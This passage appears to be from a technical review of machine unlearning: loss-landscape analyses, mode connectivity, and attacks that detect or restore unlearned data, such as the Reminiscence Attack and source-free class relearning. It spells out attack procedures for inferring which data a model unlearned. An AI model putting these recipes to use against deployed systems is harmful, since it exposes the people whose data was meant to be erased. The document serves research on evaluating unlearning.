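These results also don't confirm those of Xiao and colleagues. The basin ratio measures how the loss varies over a broad region around the model, and random directions could easily miss the sharp minimum beside the plateau. A model could therefore have a lower basin ratio or a sharp minimum without having both.

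### Low-loss paths between unlearned models

Two separately trained networks can often be joined by a path through weight space along which the loss stays low, a phenomenon known as *mode connectivity*. Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, looked for such paths between unlearned models. They started from one trained model and unlearned it twice, changing the random seed, the optimiser, the order of the training data or the unlearning method. This gave two sets of weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. A path $\phi(t)$ runs from $w_1$ at $t=0$ to $w_2$ at $t=1$, and it counts as connecting them if, at every point,

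$$L_r(\phi(t)) \le (1-t)\,L_r(w_1) + t\,L_r(w_2),$$

$$L_f(\phi(t)) \ge (1-t)\,L_f(w_1) + t\,L_f(w_2).$$

The loss on the retain set must not bulge upwards between the two models, and the loss on the forget set must not sag. The simplest candidate is the straight line $(1-t)w_1 + t w_2$. If that fails, a curve may still work:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,m + t^2 w_2,$$

where extra training finds the point $m$ that bends the path around obstacles. Cheng and Amiri evaluated 16 evenly spaced models on each path, using accuracy and similar measures.

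The second condition requires the forget-set loss to stay high, but not to match a retrained model's. A path can therefore satisfy the definition even if some models along it have forgotten far too much.

On classification tasks, gradient ascent gave the smoothest paths, both straight and curved, especially for small forget sets. With random relabelling and SalUn, results on the forget set got worse in the middle of the path, more so on straight paths than on curved ones. SalUn generally unlearns well, so effective unlearning does not guarantee a smooth path. Smooth paths were hard to find between a model unlearned with ordinary gradients and one unlearned with second-order optimisation, which also uses curvature.

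In an expanded version of the paper, Cheng and Amiri (2026) measured barrier height, which is how far the forget-set measures rise above the worse of the two endpoints. The highest barrier averaged 3.0 when only the random seed differed, 8.1 when only one model used second-order optimisation, and 8.8 when only one had seen its data in a planned order. They take the higher barriers as a sign that the models lie in separate basins.

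A smooth path can also join two bad models. In a test on language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, the highest barrier fell from 18.1 for the smallest model and a 1% forget set to zero for the largest model and a 10% forget set, while the quality of unlearning got worse. Cheng and Amiri nevertheless propose smoothness as a sign that a forget set is easy to unlearn, because a set chosen to be hard gave a barrier of 18.5 and an easy one gave 10.3. Smoothness accompanied worse unlearning in the first result and an easier forget set in the second, so it is at best a guide when the model and the size of the forget set stay the same.

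### Similar loss, different privacy

The most relevant result for membership inference comes from a path between two language models that had unlearned news articles with RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal representations of the text to be forgotten. Models along the path barely differed in how much forgotten text they could reproduce, how well they answered questions about it, or how much they knew about retained text, but their privacy leakage scores ranged from +100 to −100.

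This score compares a membership attack on the unlearned model with the same attack on a retrained one, and the ideal score is zero. Depending on its sign, a score far from zero means either that the forgotten text still looks like training data or that it looks less familiar than text the model has never seen. The path between these extremes presumably passes through models with a score near zero, which could not have been identified with the other measures.

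Cheng and Amiri list RMU among the methods for which smooth paths can connect poorly unlearned models. The result therefore shows that standard measures can miss large differences in privacy, but not that they do so when both models have unlearned well.

Their second example is less convincing. In classifying relations between drugs in biomedical text, accuracy on the forget set was stable along a path, while accuracy on the retain set and test data varied substantially. This path is hardly low-loss on the retain set, so it is weak evidence about models that share a basin.

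Cheng and Amiri also followed the straight line from the original language model to an unlearned one. For much of the way the model behaved like the original, and then it changed quickly. It first lost the ability to repeat the forgotten text word for word, and later lost knowledge of the content. An unlearned model that had stopped just past the first change would no longer recite the text but would still retain much of its content.

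### Comparisons with a retrained model

Neither Tang and Khanna nor Xiao and colleagues include a retrained model in their loss surfaces. *Ascent Fails to Forget* includes one as a control, but only for a toy problem, in which a model has to separate positive points from negative ones and the forget set is two of the positive points. Retraining without those two points leads to the same global minimum the original model had reached. Combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the remaining data moves the original model to a local minimum, where it draws the wrong boundary between the points.

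The 2025 version of Cheng and Amiri's work connects unlearned models only to one another. The 2026 version adds straight paths from unlearned models to a retrained model, tested on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. For most unlearning methods, the path had a barrier on the forget-set measures, even when the two models were about equally useful otherwise. The only exception was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a language model to treat the forgotten answers as bad.

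Cheng and Amiri conclude that most unlearning methods reach their results through a different internal mechanism than retraining does. They rely on *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), in which fine-tuned image models with no straight low-loss path to the original model also responded differently when a visual cue in the images changed. The general link between straight paths and shared mechanisms is only a conjecture there. The paper also reports curved low-loss paths between models that worked differently, so a curved path is not evidence that two models work the same way.

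A barrier on a straight line can also arise between models that compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden neurons, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, that outputs the first minus the second always outputs $x$. Swapping the two neurons changes the weights but not the output. Halfway along the straight line between the two versions, every weight is zero, so the output is zero too. For this reason, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes, straight low-loss paths usually require models that share their early training or whose neurons have been matched first.

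An image classifier retrained from random weights shares no training with the unlearned model, so a loss barrier between them would mean little without a second retrained model for comparison. This is less of a problem for TOFU, where retraining normally means fine-tuning the same pretrained language model on the retain set alone, so the two models share most of their training.

The sample-wise plots of Xiao and colleagues lack a control that *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) provides in another form. Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers on the retain set alone, much as in the dashed lines of those plots, and accuracy on the forget set rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. When they did the same with a model retrained without the forget set, accuracy stayed at 50%. They could predict how well an unlearned model would resist this recovery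 from how far its weights were from the original model's and whether a straight low-loss path connected the two.

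## Why does unlearning leave a sharp minimum close by?

Suppose a model has a single weight, and two images both have a loss of 1.0 at the weight's current value. The model was trained on one image and later unlearned it, but it was never trained on the other. The unlearned image's loss has a curvature of 50 and reaches its minimum of zero if the weight moves by 0.2. The held-out image's loss has a curvature of 2 and reaches its minimum of 0.75 if the weight moves by 0.5 in the same direction. At a distance $d$ from its minimum, a parabola with curvature $c$ is $\tfrac12cd^2$ above that minimum. This height is 1.0 for the unlearned image and 0.25 for the held-out image, and adding it to each minimum gives a loss of 1.0 for both.

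| | Forgotten image | Unseen image |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the current weight | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slope towards the minimum | 10 | 1 |
| Loss after a move of 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the correct label after the move | 78% | 40% |

Before the move, the model gives each image's correct label the same 37% probability, so an attacker who sees only the output can't tell the images apart, but can after a move of 0.1.

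The original model had almost no loss on the forgotten image, so its weights are a low-loss point for that image. Unlearning moves the weights away from this point until the loss on the image resembles the loss on unseen data. If the loss rises by $L$ over a distance $d$, the average slope on the straight line back is $L/d$. If the loss along that line is a parabola with its minimum at the original weights, its curvature is $2L/d^2$. A method that reaches the same loss with half the movement therefore leaves a minimum that is four times as sharp. Fast methods tend to move the weights less because they train for only a few epochs. Retraining from new random weights usually ends far from the original model, so this argument gives no reason to expect a low-loss point near a retrained model.

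This follows from arithmetic, but it doesn't prove that unseen images lack such a minimum. A large network can probably fit almost any single image after a small change to its weights. The claim that forgotten data have closer or sharper minima than unseen data is based on observations, including the loss plots described earlier.

Distance is also only a partial explanation. Consistent with it, Siddiqui and colleagues found that models closer to their original weights recovered forgotten data more easily. But Xiao and colleagues measured how far weights moved under their own unlearning method, which aims to remove residuals. Most changes were below 0.0005 on their scale, about a third of the smallest change they found between random models. A small change in the weights can apparently remove a residual if it affects the right things.

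### Class-wise unlearning: the class stays together in the hidden layers

An image classifier's hidden layers turn each image into a list of numbers, its *features* $h$. The last layer gives each class $c$ a score $w_c\cdot h$, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Changing the last layer so that horse images get a low horse score is enough to stop the model from predicting "horse". The hidden layers can still give all horse images similar features.

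If the feature vectors of the unlearned class still point in roughly the same direction, a short move of the class's weight vector $w_c$ brings the class back. Suppose the class is horses and every horse's feature vector has length 10. The average of these vectors might have length 9 if they are tightly clustered and 3 if they are scattered. Moving $w_c$ a distance $a$ along the average raises the horse score, averaged over the horses, by $a$ times that length. Raising it by 9 points therefore takes a move of 1 for the tight cluster and 3 for the scattered one. At equal confidence, the curvature of the class's average loss along this direction grows roughly with the square of the length, so the tight cluster also has the sharper minimum.

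Xiao and colleagues looked for such clusters in models that had unlearned one CIFAR-20 class, such as "fruit and vegetables". They projected the hidden features into two dimensions with t-SNE and measured how widely the forgotten class was spread, how compact it was and how much it overlapped with other classes. A much smaller spread than in the retrained model suggests that the unlearned model still treats the class as a group. The variance within the class differed from the retrained model's by 352 after unlearning with RUM, and by less than 3 with Xiao and colleagues' own method.

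The size of this contrast is hard to interpret because the measures describe t-SNE projections, which distort distances and densities, so 352 has no natural unit. The direction is more credible, because *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a class left out of training is only loosely grouped in a retrained model's features.

Xiao and colleagues then combined the three measures into one score for how far each unlearned model's features were from the retrained model's. The score correlated with the accuracy of their fine-tuning attack at 0.88. If each method contributes one point, there are only about a dozen points, and the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.6 to 0.97. The correlation also doesn't show that clustering causes the leak, because a method that changes the model very little would leave both a tight cluster and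 a nearby minimum.

The explanation for the clusters is even more tentative. Xiao and colleagues say that methods based on random relabelling, including SalUn and RUM, are "likely" vulnerable because they mainly change weights near the output. But they measured the features, and we can't tell from those measurements which weights changed.

### Restoring a class by changing only the last layer

A more direct test is to freeze the hidden layers and see whether a new last layer can recover the class. One version, a *linear probe*, trains the last layer on real, labelled images of all classes to see whether a straight boundary in feature space can separate the forgotten class from the others. But labelled images of horses can teach a model about horses even if it had never seen one, so a high score may only mean that the features are good.

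Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, ran linear probes and also designed a test that needs no images at all. It works as follows for CIFAR-10:

1. Draw random feature vectors from a normal distribution and pass them through the unlearned model's last layer, until there are 500,000 for each remaining class.
2. For each class, keep the 500 vectors that the model classifies most confidently and the 500 it classifies least confidently.
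3. Leave the labels of the confident vectors alone, and relabel the uncertain ones as the forgotten class.
4. Train only the last layer on these vectors, then test it on real images.

They applied the same test to models retrained without the forgotten class. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on test images of that class, averaged over ten choices of class.

| Method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
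|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0% | 32.7% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 32.0% | 0.1% | 33.5% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 33.2% | 1.0% | 75.0% |
| NegGrad | 0% | 23.1% | 0.2% | 69.3% |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 80.9% | 0% | 35.7% |
| DELETE | 0% | 95.2% | 0% | 61.4% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 0% | 97.1% |

The retrained model is the baseline because it never saw the forgotten class. With a last layer trained on random vectors, it still recognised about a third of that class's images on CIFAR-10 and almost half on CIFAR-100, so recovery of that size isn't evidence of a residual. By this standard, fine-tuning left no detectable trace on average, while Bad Teacher left a clear one on both datasets. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set and the original model on everything else, which may change the predictions while leaving the class's features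 clustered together.

The other methods are less consistent. SCRUB matched retraining on CIFAR-10 but was far above it on CIFAR-100, and SalUn did the reverse. Whether a class stays together seems to depend on the data and the training settings as much as on the method. The test also lowers accuracy on the remaining classes, by about three points for the retrained CIFAR-10 model and four for Bad Teacher.

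When the forgotten class was horses, accuracy recovered more where the feature plots showed the class still clustered. Bad Teacher left the horse features in a compact group, and accuracy on horses rose from 0% to 99.8%. NegGrad scattered them, and accuracy rose only from 0.1% to 11.0%. The corresponding retrained model reached about 38%, so horses were harder to learn after NegGrad than for a model never trained on them.

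Dehghani and colleagues also prove that one training step with the artificial vectors raises the forgotten class's expected score relative to another class's if the average artificial vector points in a similar enough direction to the forgotten class's average real feature vector. This condition is sufficient, but it doesn't explain the strongest results. For Bad Teacher on CIFAR-10, the two averages pointed in slightly opposite directions for all ten classes, and recovery was still nearly complete in most of them. A correction term in the proof allows for this, but the proof doesn't cover later steps.

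A failed recovery attempt is weak evidence of forgetting. In another run that used Bad Teacher to unlearn horses, ordinary random vectors restored accuracy to 98.6%, but when Dehghani and colleagues made every entry of the vectors positive, accuracy reached only 0.1% on the same unlearned model.

The trace does not seem to be confined to the hidden layers. Xiao and colleagues queried unlearned models and trained substitute models on the answers. Their class-wise attack still worked on these copies, which had different weights, so the original models' outputs must have carried some of the trace. Dehghani and colleagues found that Bad Teacher models assigned images of the forgotten class to other classes with an average confidence of 26%, compared with 96% for correctly classified images of the remaining classes. A copy could plausibly learn from this gap in confidence which images form a separate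 group.

The last layer also can't fully explain the flat plateau in the class-wise plots, because the usual classification loss still slopes steeply along $w_c$ when the model is confidently wrong. The plateau may come from weights in earlier layers, or from a colour scale that hides differences between high losses.

### Sample-wise unlearning: the model stops too early

When the unlearned images come from many classes, the hidden layers can't keep them together as one class. Xiao and colleagues instead attribute the nearby sharp minimum to "pseudo-convergence", in which the unlearned model's accuracy is similar to a retrained model's, but its weights haven't settled into a minimum for the retained data.

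After unlearning with gradient ascent on CIFAR-20, for example, the model classified 80.7% of the retained training images correctly, compared with almost 100% for the retrained model. Its accuracy on the forgotten images also fell, partly because of this general damage. When training on the retained images repairs the damage, it can also restore accuracy on the forgotten ones.

A model with two weights shows when this happens. Suppose the loss on the forgotten image has a curvature of 50 in both directions, and the loss on the retained images has a curvature of 50 in the first direction and none in the second. Both losses are zero at the original weights.

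| Unlearning moves the weights by 0.2 | Forgotten loss | Retained loss | Forgotten loss after training on retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the first direction | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Along the second direction | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

In the first case, training on the retained images lowers their loss by returning the model to its original weights, which also restores the forgotten image. In the second case, the retained images provide no gradient, so the model stays where it is. The forgotten image still has an equally sharp minimum 0.2 away, and training on that image would reach it. Letting a model converge on its retained data can therefore stop this kind of recovery without removing the minimum.

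The division is less clean in real networks. In an experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues, training on the retained data alone also restored correct predictions on memorised images, which a retrained model got wrong.

To measure pseudo-convergence, Xiao and colleagues recorded how much accuracy on the forgotten images rose during fine-tuning on retained data. It rose by 14.85 percentage points for gradient ascent and by 1.26 points for their own method. Across methods, the rise had a correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the sample-wise attack. This correlation is weaker support than it seems, because the attack consists of the same fine-tuning followed by LiRA. If fine-tuning makes the model much better at the forgotten images, they will naturally be easier to identify with LiRA.

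The more basic claim, that incomplete convergence causes the leak, has mixed support. On CIFAR-20, SCRUB had the lowest accuracy on retained images of any method, at 76.6%, but it leaked less than gradient ascent and two methods based on influence and Fisher information, which kept between 86% and 88%. A model's distance from convergence seems to matter less than whether moving back toward convergence would also restore its performance on the forgotten data.

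### Leaving a minimum doesn't remove it

The two explanations so far come from experiments. In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) mathematically explain an earlier step, in which unlearning pushes the model out of its original minimum. They use *linear stability analysis*, approximating the loss near a minimum as a quadratic to calculate whether small displacements shrink or grow.

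They study NegGrad, with $\alpha$ now the weight on the forget set. If $w$ is the displacement from the original minimum and $\eta$ the learning rate, one step is

$$w \leftarrow \left(I - \eta(1-\alpha)H_r + \eta\alpha H_f\right)w,$$

where $H_r$ and $H_f$ are the Hessians on the current batches of retained and forgotten examples. The retained data pull the model back, and the forgotten data push it away. In a direction that only the forgotten data care about, nothing pulls back, and the displacement grows at every step.

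The analysis assumes that the gradient of every single example is zero at the original minimum. Ascent then has almost nothing to work with at first, and the displacement has to build up from small random differences between batches. How easily it does so depends on what Chang and Khanna call *coherence*, the extent to which examples are curved in the same directions. For a single set of examples with Hessians $H_i$, they define a matrix $S_{ij}=\|H_i^{1/2}H_j^{1/2}\|_F$ and the coherence

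$$\sigma = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(S)}{\max_i \lambda_{\max}(H_i)}.$$

Suppose each of $n$ examples has curvature in only one direction, and the amount of curvature is the same for all of them. Then $\sigma$ is 1 if no two examples share a direction and $n$ if they all do. For unlearning, each $H_i$ becomes a weighted mixture of the Hessians of one retained and one forgotten example, and $\sigma$ is computed over all such pairs.

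Let $D$ be the average of these mixtures, $n_r$ and $n_f$ the sizes of the two sets, and $B$ the batch size. Chang and Khanna prove that the expected squared displacement grows without limit if

$$\lambda_{\max}(D) \ge \frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\eta\left((1-\alpha)\,n_f\sqrt{n_r/B-1}+\alpha\, n_r\sqrt{n_f/B-1}\right)}.$$

With 50 examples in each set, $\alpha=0.1$ and batches of 10, the right-hand side is about $0.014\,\sigma/\eta$. With a learning rate of 1 and $\lambda_{\max}(D)=2$, the model is certain to leave the minimum if $\sigma$ is below about 141. High curvature and small, noisy batches make escape easier, and high coherence makes it harder. A second theorem shows that below a related threshold, the model returns to the minimum for at least some Hessians. In simulations with artificial Hessians, the boundary between escape and return was close to both thresholds, especially for batches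 of 10 or more.

The theorems imply that sharp minima are easier to leave. But moving the weights doesn't change the landscape, so the old minimum is still there after the model leaves it. "Success" in this theory means only that the displacement grows. The quadratic approximation fails once the model is far from the minimum, so the theory can't predict where the model ends up or whether it will behave like a retrained one.

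### Does memorisation make forgetting easier or harder?

Chang and Khanna conclude from the theory that the more a model memorises, the more easily it forgets. They consider artificial data in which each example combines a signal shared by its class with its own random noise. If the signal is weak, a network has to memorise the noise. Random noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the examples' curvatures have little in common. Coherence is therefore low, and the model should leave the minimum more easily.

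This conclusion isn't fully proved. For a two-layer network, Chang and Khanna derive upper bounds on the numerator and denominator of $\sigma$, then divide the first by the second. The result is smaller for weak signals than for strong ones, by a factor of at most two. But the quotient of two upper bounds doesn't bound $\sigma$ itself, so the actual coherence could behave differently.

The experiments are consistent with this. Chang and Khanna trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with different amounts of added noise, expecting more noise to cause more memorisation, and then unlearned a tenth of the training set.

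| Unlearning step | Forget-set loss, noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.3 | Noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1.49 |
| 450 | 2.50 | 2.93 | 5.58 |

The theory predicts this slow start followed by rapid growth. The difference between the two lower noise levels is small compared with the variation between runs, but the models clearly stopped fitting the noisiest images sooner. By step 450, all three losses were above 2.3, the loss from guessing evenly among ten classes. At that point, unlearning had raised the loss on the forgotten images too far, especially on the noisiest ones.

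Tang and Khanna, by contrast, treat highly memorised examples as the hardest to unlearn. The two views are compatible if "hard" means something different in each. For a memorised example such as the cat labelled "chair", the loss may rise quickly but still have far to rise, and a method can easily stop too early or too late. Chang and Khanna measure how fast the loss rises, while others measure how close the model comes to a retrained one.

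In a third view, Li and colleagues say that the original model strongly memorises "boundary" samples, which it classifies with low confidence. They claim that these samples lie in high-curvature regions and tend to remain only partly unlearned after uniform updates, while high-confidence samples lie in flat regions and are harmed by updates driven by the boundary samples.

The paper presents this as a theorem, but the proof assumes the high curvature instead of deriving it, and the paper reports no measurement of that curvature. The assumption is reasonable for the loss as a function of the logit, which curves most when the model's prediction is uncertain. But curvature in the weights also depends on how the logit responds to them, which could strengthen or cancel this effect.

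Li and colleagues' definition of memorisation also conflicts with the other two. They measure memorisation by how much removing an example would change the weights, which they approximate by the size of the example's gradient. Under Chang and Khanna's assumption, every example's gradient is zero at the minimum, so no example would count as memorised.

Li and colleagues have evidence that different samples need different treatment. On CIFAR-10, when their method gave confident and uncertain samples different targets, accuracy on the forget set was 82.3%, close to the 82.1% on test images. When it treated all samples the same way, accuracy on the forget set stayed above 95%. This supports the method, but explanations unrelated to curvature would fit the result equally well.

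### The forget set doesn't contain the target

An unlearning procedure might avoid this problem if it stopped exactly where a retrained model would be. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on this for *local* methods, which use only gradients from the forget set.

Their proof concerns linear regression with more weights than data points, trained in two stages. One model trains on dataset A and then B, and another trains on B and then A. They learn from the same data but end up with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between their weights after $t$ steps, and $X$ holds the $k$ forgotten inputs,

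$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)^t\Delta_0 .$$

Any difference between the two models in a direction covered by the forgotten inputs grows exponentially. If each step multiplies it by 1.1, a difference of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. Their predictions on test data move apart too, so after enough steps the models can't both be close to the same retrained model. The forget-set gradients contain no information about which stage came first, so the method can't correct for the order.

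Yu and colleagues found similar effects in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then made it unlearn one of them, a set of refusals to unsafe requests. With gradient ascent on the smallest Llama model, the average log probability of refusals fell by 5.3 to 7.9 when the model had learned them in one of the first three stages, but by only 0.18 when it had learned them last. Most other combinations of model and method also unlearned slowly when the refusals were learned last. This may be because a model that has just been trained on a dataset is very near a minimum for it, where gradients are small and ascent starts slowly. That conjecture would fit the linear-stability account.

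The theorem explains less about image classifiers than its title suggests. It requires training in stages, and it doesn't cover methods that use retained data, as most of the image methods in this section do. It also doesn't address sharpness, and an unlearned model could differ from the retrained model without having a sharp minimum nearby. But it does show why raising the forget-set loss to a sensible level isn't enough. Many sets of weights have that loss, and a method that stops at the first one it reaches will usually end up close to the original weights.

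## How does a short fine-tuning run reveal which data were unlearned?

The loss minimum that unlearning leaves behind may not show in a model's outputs, but a short fine-tuning run can reveal it. An attacker who has the weights can train the model for a few dozen steps on data they suspect was unlearned and count how many steps the model needs to learn it.

Researchers used this idea as a metric before anyone built an attack on it. *Relearn time* is the number of epochs, or passes through the data, that an unlearned model needs before its loss on the forget set falls to a fixed threshold. The metric was too coarse to distinguish most of the methods in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), because they recovered the original model's loss within one epoch. A short relearn time also doesn't prove that a model retains the forgotten data's influence. *The Unseen Threat*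 (2026) reports that an image classifier retrained without the forgotten data also learned it in one epoch.

The Reminiscence Attack of Xiao and colleagues counts training steps instead of epochs and compares the suspected data with data the model was never trained on. It has one version for whole classes and another for individual images.

### What the older attacks look for

LiRA compares a model's confidence in an image with that of models that trained on the image and models that did not. Unlearning can make this comparison misleading. Suppose that, on LiRA's logit scale, confidence in an image averages 5 in models that trained on it, 1 in models that never saw it and −2 in models that unlearned it too aggressively. LiRA would treat a value of −2 as strong evidence that the image was never in the training set.

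Kurmanji and colleagues added the missing comparison in an attack that Xiao and colleagues call MIA-UP, for "user privacy". The attacker trains shadow models and runs the target's unlearning algorithm on each one with many forget sets. For every image, the attacker fits one normal distribution to the confidences of models that unlearned it and another to those of models that never saw it. A value of −2 now points to unlearning. The attacker has to know the unlearning algorithm, and the attack becomes unreliable if the attacker's unlearning differs from what the model's owner did.

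Xiao and colleagues describe a simpler MIA-UP, in which a binary classifier learns to separate the shadow models' outputs on unlearned data from their outputs on test data. This seems to drop LiRA's main strength, its separate calibration for each image. They also don't test U-LiRA, a stronger attack from *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) that keeps this calibration. An attack that beats their MIA-UP may therefore not beat the best attack on a model's outputs.

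None of these attacks can separate unlearned from never-seen images that get the same confidences, whereas fine-tuning sometimes can.

### The attack on a class

The attacker has some images of a class and wants to know whether the model unlearned that class or never saw it. The attack works as follows:

1. Give all the images of the candidate class the same label.
2. Collect a larger reference set from other classes outside the model's training data, and record the model's outputs on it.
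3. Fine-tune the model with a loss that has two parts. One rewards the chosen label on the candidate images, and the other keeps the outputs on the reference images close to the recorded ones.
4. Check the accuracy on the candidate images after each step. Stop when it passes a threshold, or after 75 steps.
5. Repeat from the unlearned model's weights with learning rates of 0.001, 0.005, 0.007 and 0.01.

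Retained training data would be the ideal reference set, because they restrict the model to weights that still work for its other classes. The attacker usually doesn't have them, so he or she uses images from other unseen classes instead.

If the candidate class takes $I_j$ steps at learning rate $j$, its score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{J\,I_{\max}}\sum_{j=1}^{J} I_j,$$

where $J$ is the number of learning rates and $I_{\max}$ is the maximum number of steps, here 4 and 75. Suppose one class takes 40, 12, 9 and 7 steps. The total is 68 out of a possible 300, so the score is 1 − 68/300 = 0.77. Another class doesn't reach the threshold at the lowest learning rate, which counts as 75 steps, and takes 52, 41 and 32 steps at the others. Its total is 200 and its score is 0.33. An attacker who flags every class with a score above 0.5 would say that the model had unlearned the first class and never seen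 the second.

The attack measures accuracy on the same images it trains on, so it tests how fast the model can fit those images, not whether the model learns to recognise new images of the class.

Xiao and colleagues set the accuracy threshold at 75% in the text of their paper but at 90% in the algorithm listing. The reported results probably come from 75%, because they found that thresholds between 70% and 80% worked best against the five unlearning methods they tried. The algorithm also trains each candidate towards an "assigned unlearned label", but the listing doesn't include a rule for choosing one for a class that the model never had. If the forgotten class is assigned its old output and unseen classes are assigned an unused one, the old output's weights could account for some of the difference in speed.

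### What speed has to do with sharpness

The attack doesn't measure slope or curvature. They affect the score through the way gradient descent works. If the loss is a parabola with curvature $c$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta c$. After $n$ steps, a starting loss of $L_0$ has become

$$L_n = (1-\eta c)^{2n}L_0.$$

When $\eta c$ is small, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is roughly proportional to $1/(\eta c)$, so a minimum 25 times as sharp takes about 1/25 as many steps. The next table shows the number of steps needed to lower the loss from 1.0 to 0.05.

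| Learning rate | Curvature 50 | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30 steps | 749 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 steps | 75 steps |
| 0.1 | never | 7 steps |

At a learning rate of 0.1, each step overshoots the sharp minimum and lands on the other side, four times as far away as it started, while the flat minimum is now quick to reach. The attack would then give the wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues found that the attack collapsed at this rate, but they did not investigate why, and real fine-tuning moves millions of weights at once, so overshooting may not be the cause. A rate of 0.001 worked best against most unlearning methods, but not against gradient ascent or SFRon, a related method that also trains on retained data and concentrates on the weights that matter most to the forget set. Averaging over four rates means the attacker doesn't need to know which method the owner used.

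Besides sharpness, learning speed depends on how easy a class is to learn and how much of it the model still recognises, since partial recognition leaves less to relearn. The experiment chooses the forgotten class at random in each trial, so differences in difficulty add noise but don't consistently favour the forgotten classes. This doesn't control for any recognition that remains after unlearning.

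### Results for classes

Xiao and colleagues tested 11 approximate unlearning methods, ten of them on classes and ten on individual images. For classes, they ran 50 trials with a vision transformer on CIFAR-20 and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. Each trial left five random classes out of training and unlearned a sixth, for a total of 300 candidate classes. The attacker had about 75 images per class on CIFAR-20 (3% of the class) and about 100 on CIFAR-100 (20%). LiRA and MIA-UP used all of a class's images and scored the class by the share they flagged.

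The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, where random guessing scores 50. Boundary unlearning moves the decision boundary so that forgotten images fall into neighbouring classes. Sparse fine-tuning trains on the retain set with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-20: LiRA | MIA-UP | Reminiscence | CIFAR-100: LiRA | MIA-UP | Reminiscence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
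| Retraining | 52.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.0 | 56.8 | 87.0 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 86.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.6 | 64.7 | 71.0 | 55.5 | 59.5 | 60.2 |
| Random relabelling | 50.0 | 61.4 | 95.5 | 69.0 | 56.6 | 82.5 |
| Influence update | 64.7 | 69.0 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 63.1 | 89.2 |
| Boundary unlearning | 52.5 | 65.0 | 91.1 | 81.4 | 67.2 | 84.2 |
| SCRUB | 50.4 | 50.0 | 68.8 | 64.4 | 52.7 | 61.6 |
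| Sparse fine-tuning | 50.0 | 50.3 | 63.3 | 59.5 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| SalUn | 59.3 | 67.4 | 95.3 | 69.2 | 64.3 | 81.3 |
| SFRon | 89.0 | 73.1 | 84.3 | 65.4 | 73.1 | 65.9 |
| RUM | 61.5 | 50.0 | 85.6 | 66.9 | 54.1 | 82.8 |

The most convincing result is for random relabelling on CIFAR-20. By the usual measures, the unlearned model was almost identical to a retrained one. Both classified none of the forgotten class correctly, their accuracies on retained and test images differed by less than a percentage point, and a standard membership test flagged 1.7% of the forgotten images as training data in both. Yet the Reminiscence Attack was right 95.5% of the time on the unlearned models, compared with 50.0% on the retrained ones.

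The row for the influence update on CIFAR-20 is much weaker evidence, because that method left the model with 95% accuracy on the class it was supposed to forget. The model was already past the attack's threshold before the first fine-tuning step, so the high score reflects failed unlearning rather than a hidden minimum.

Older attacks beat the Reminiscence Attack in three of the 20 comparisons on approximate methods. LiRA did so against SFRon on CIFAR-20 and against SCRUB on CIFAR-100, and MIA-UP did so against SFRon on CIFAR-100. SFRon leaves a strong trace in the model's outputs. After SFRon unlearned images from CIFAR-20, the standard membership test still flagged 87% of them as training data, so an attacker had little need for fine-tuning.

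The abstract reports accuracy up to 1.90 times that of earlier attacks. This figure seems to come from dividing 95.5% by LiRA's 50.0%, which is chance level for balanced accuracy, so the ratio could not have exceeded 2. The ratio to MIA-UP in the same row is only 1.56.

### How many classes are behind these numbers?

Xiao and colleagues also report true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1 (10%), whereas Carlini and colleagues recommend 0.1%. For random relabelling on CIFAR-20, the true positive rate was 93.75% for the Reminiscence Attack, 31.25% for LiRA and 18.75% for MIA-UP.

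All three are multiples of 6.25%, or one sixteenth, as are 68 of the 72 class-wise true positive rates in the paper. Rates computed over all 50 unlearned classes would be multiples of 2%. The attack's balanced accuracies on CIFAR-20 all fit a test on 16 unlearned and 74 unseen classes, or 90 of the 300 candidates. For example, 15 correct answers out of 16 and 72 out of 74 would give the 95.5%. The attack may have used the other 210 candidates to set its decision threshold.

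With 15 of 16 unlearned classes found, the 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate runs from about 70% to almost 100%. That is still far above chance, and the same pattern appears for several methods on both data sets. But the sample is too small to rank methods that differ by a few points. For example, LiRA's win against SFRon on CIFAR-20 would depend on seven unseen classes. A test with 74 unseen classes also can't measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, because one false alarm already gives a rate of 1.4%.

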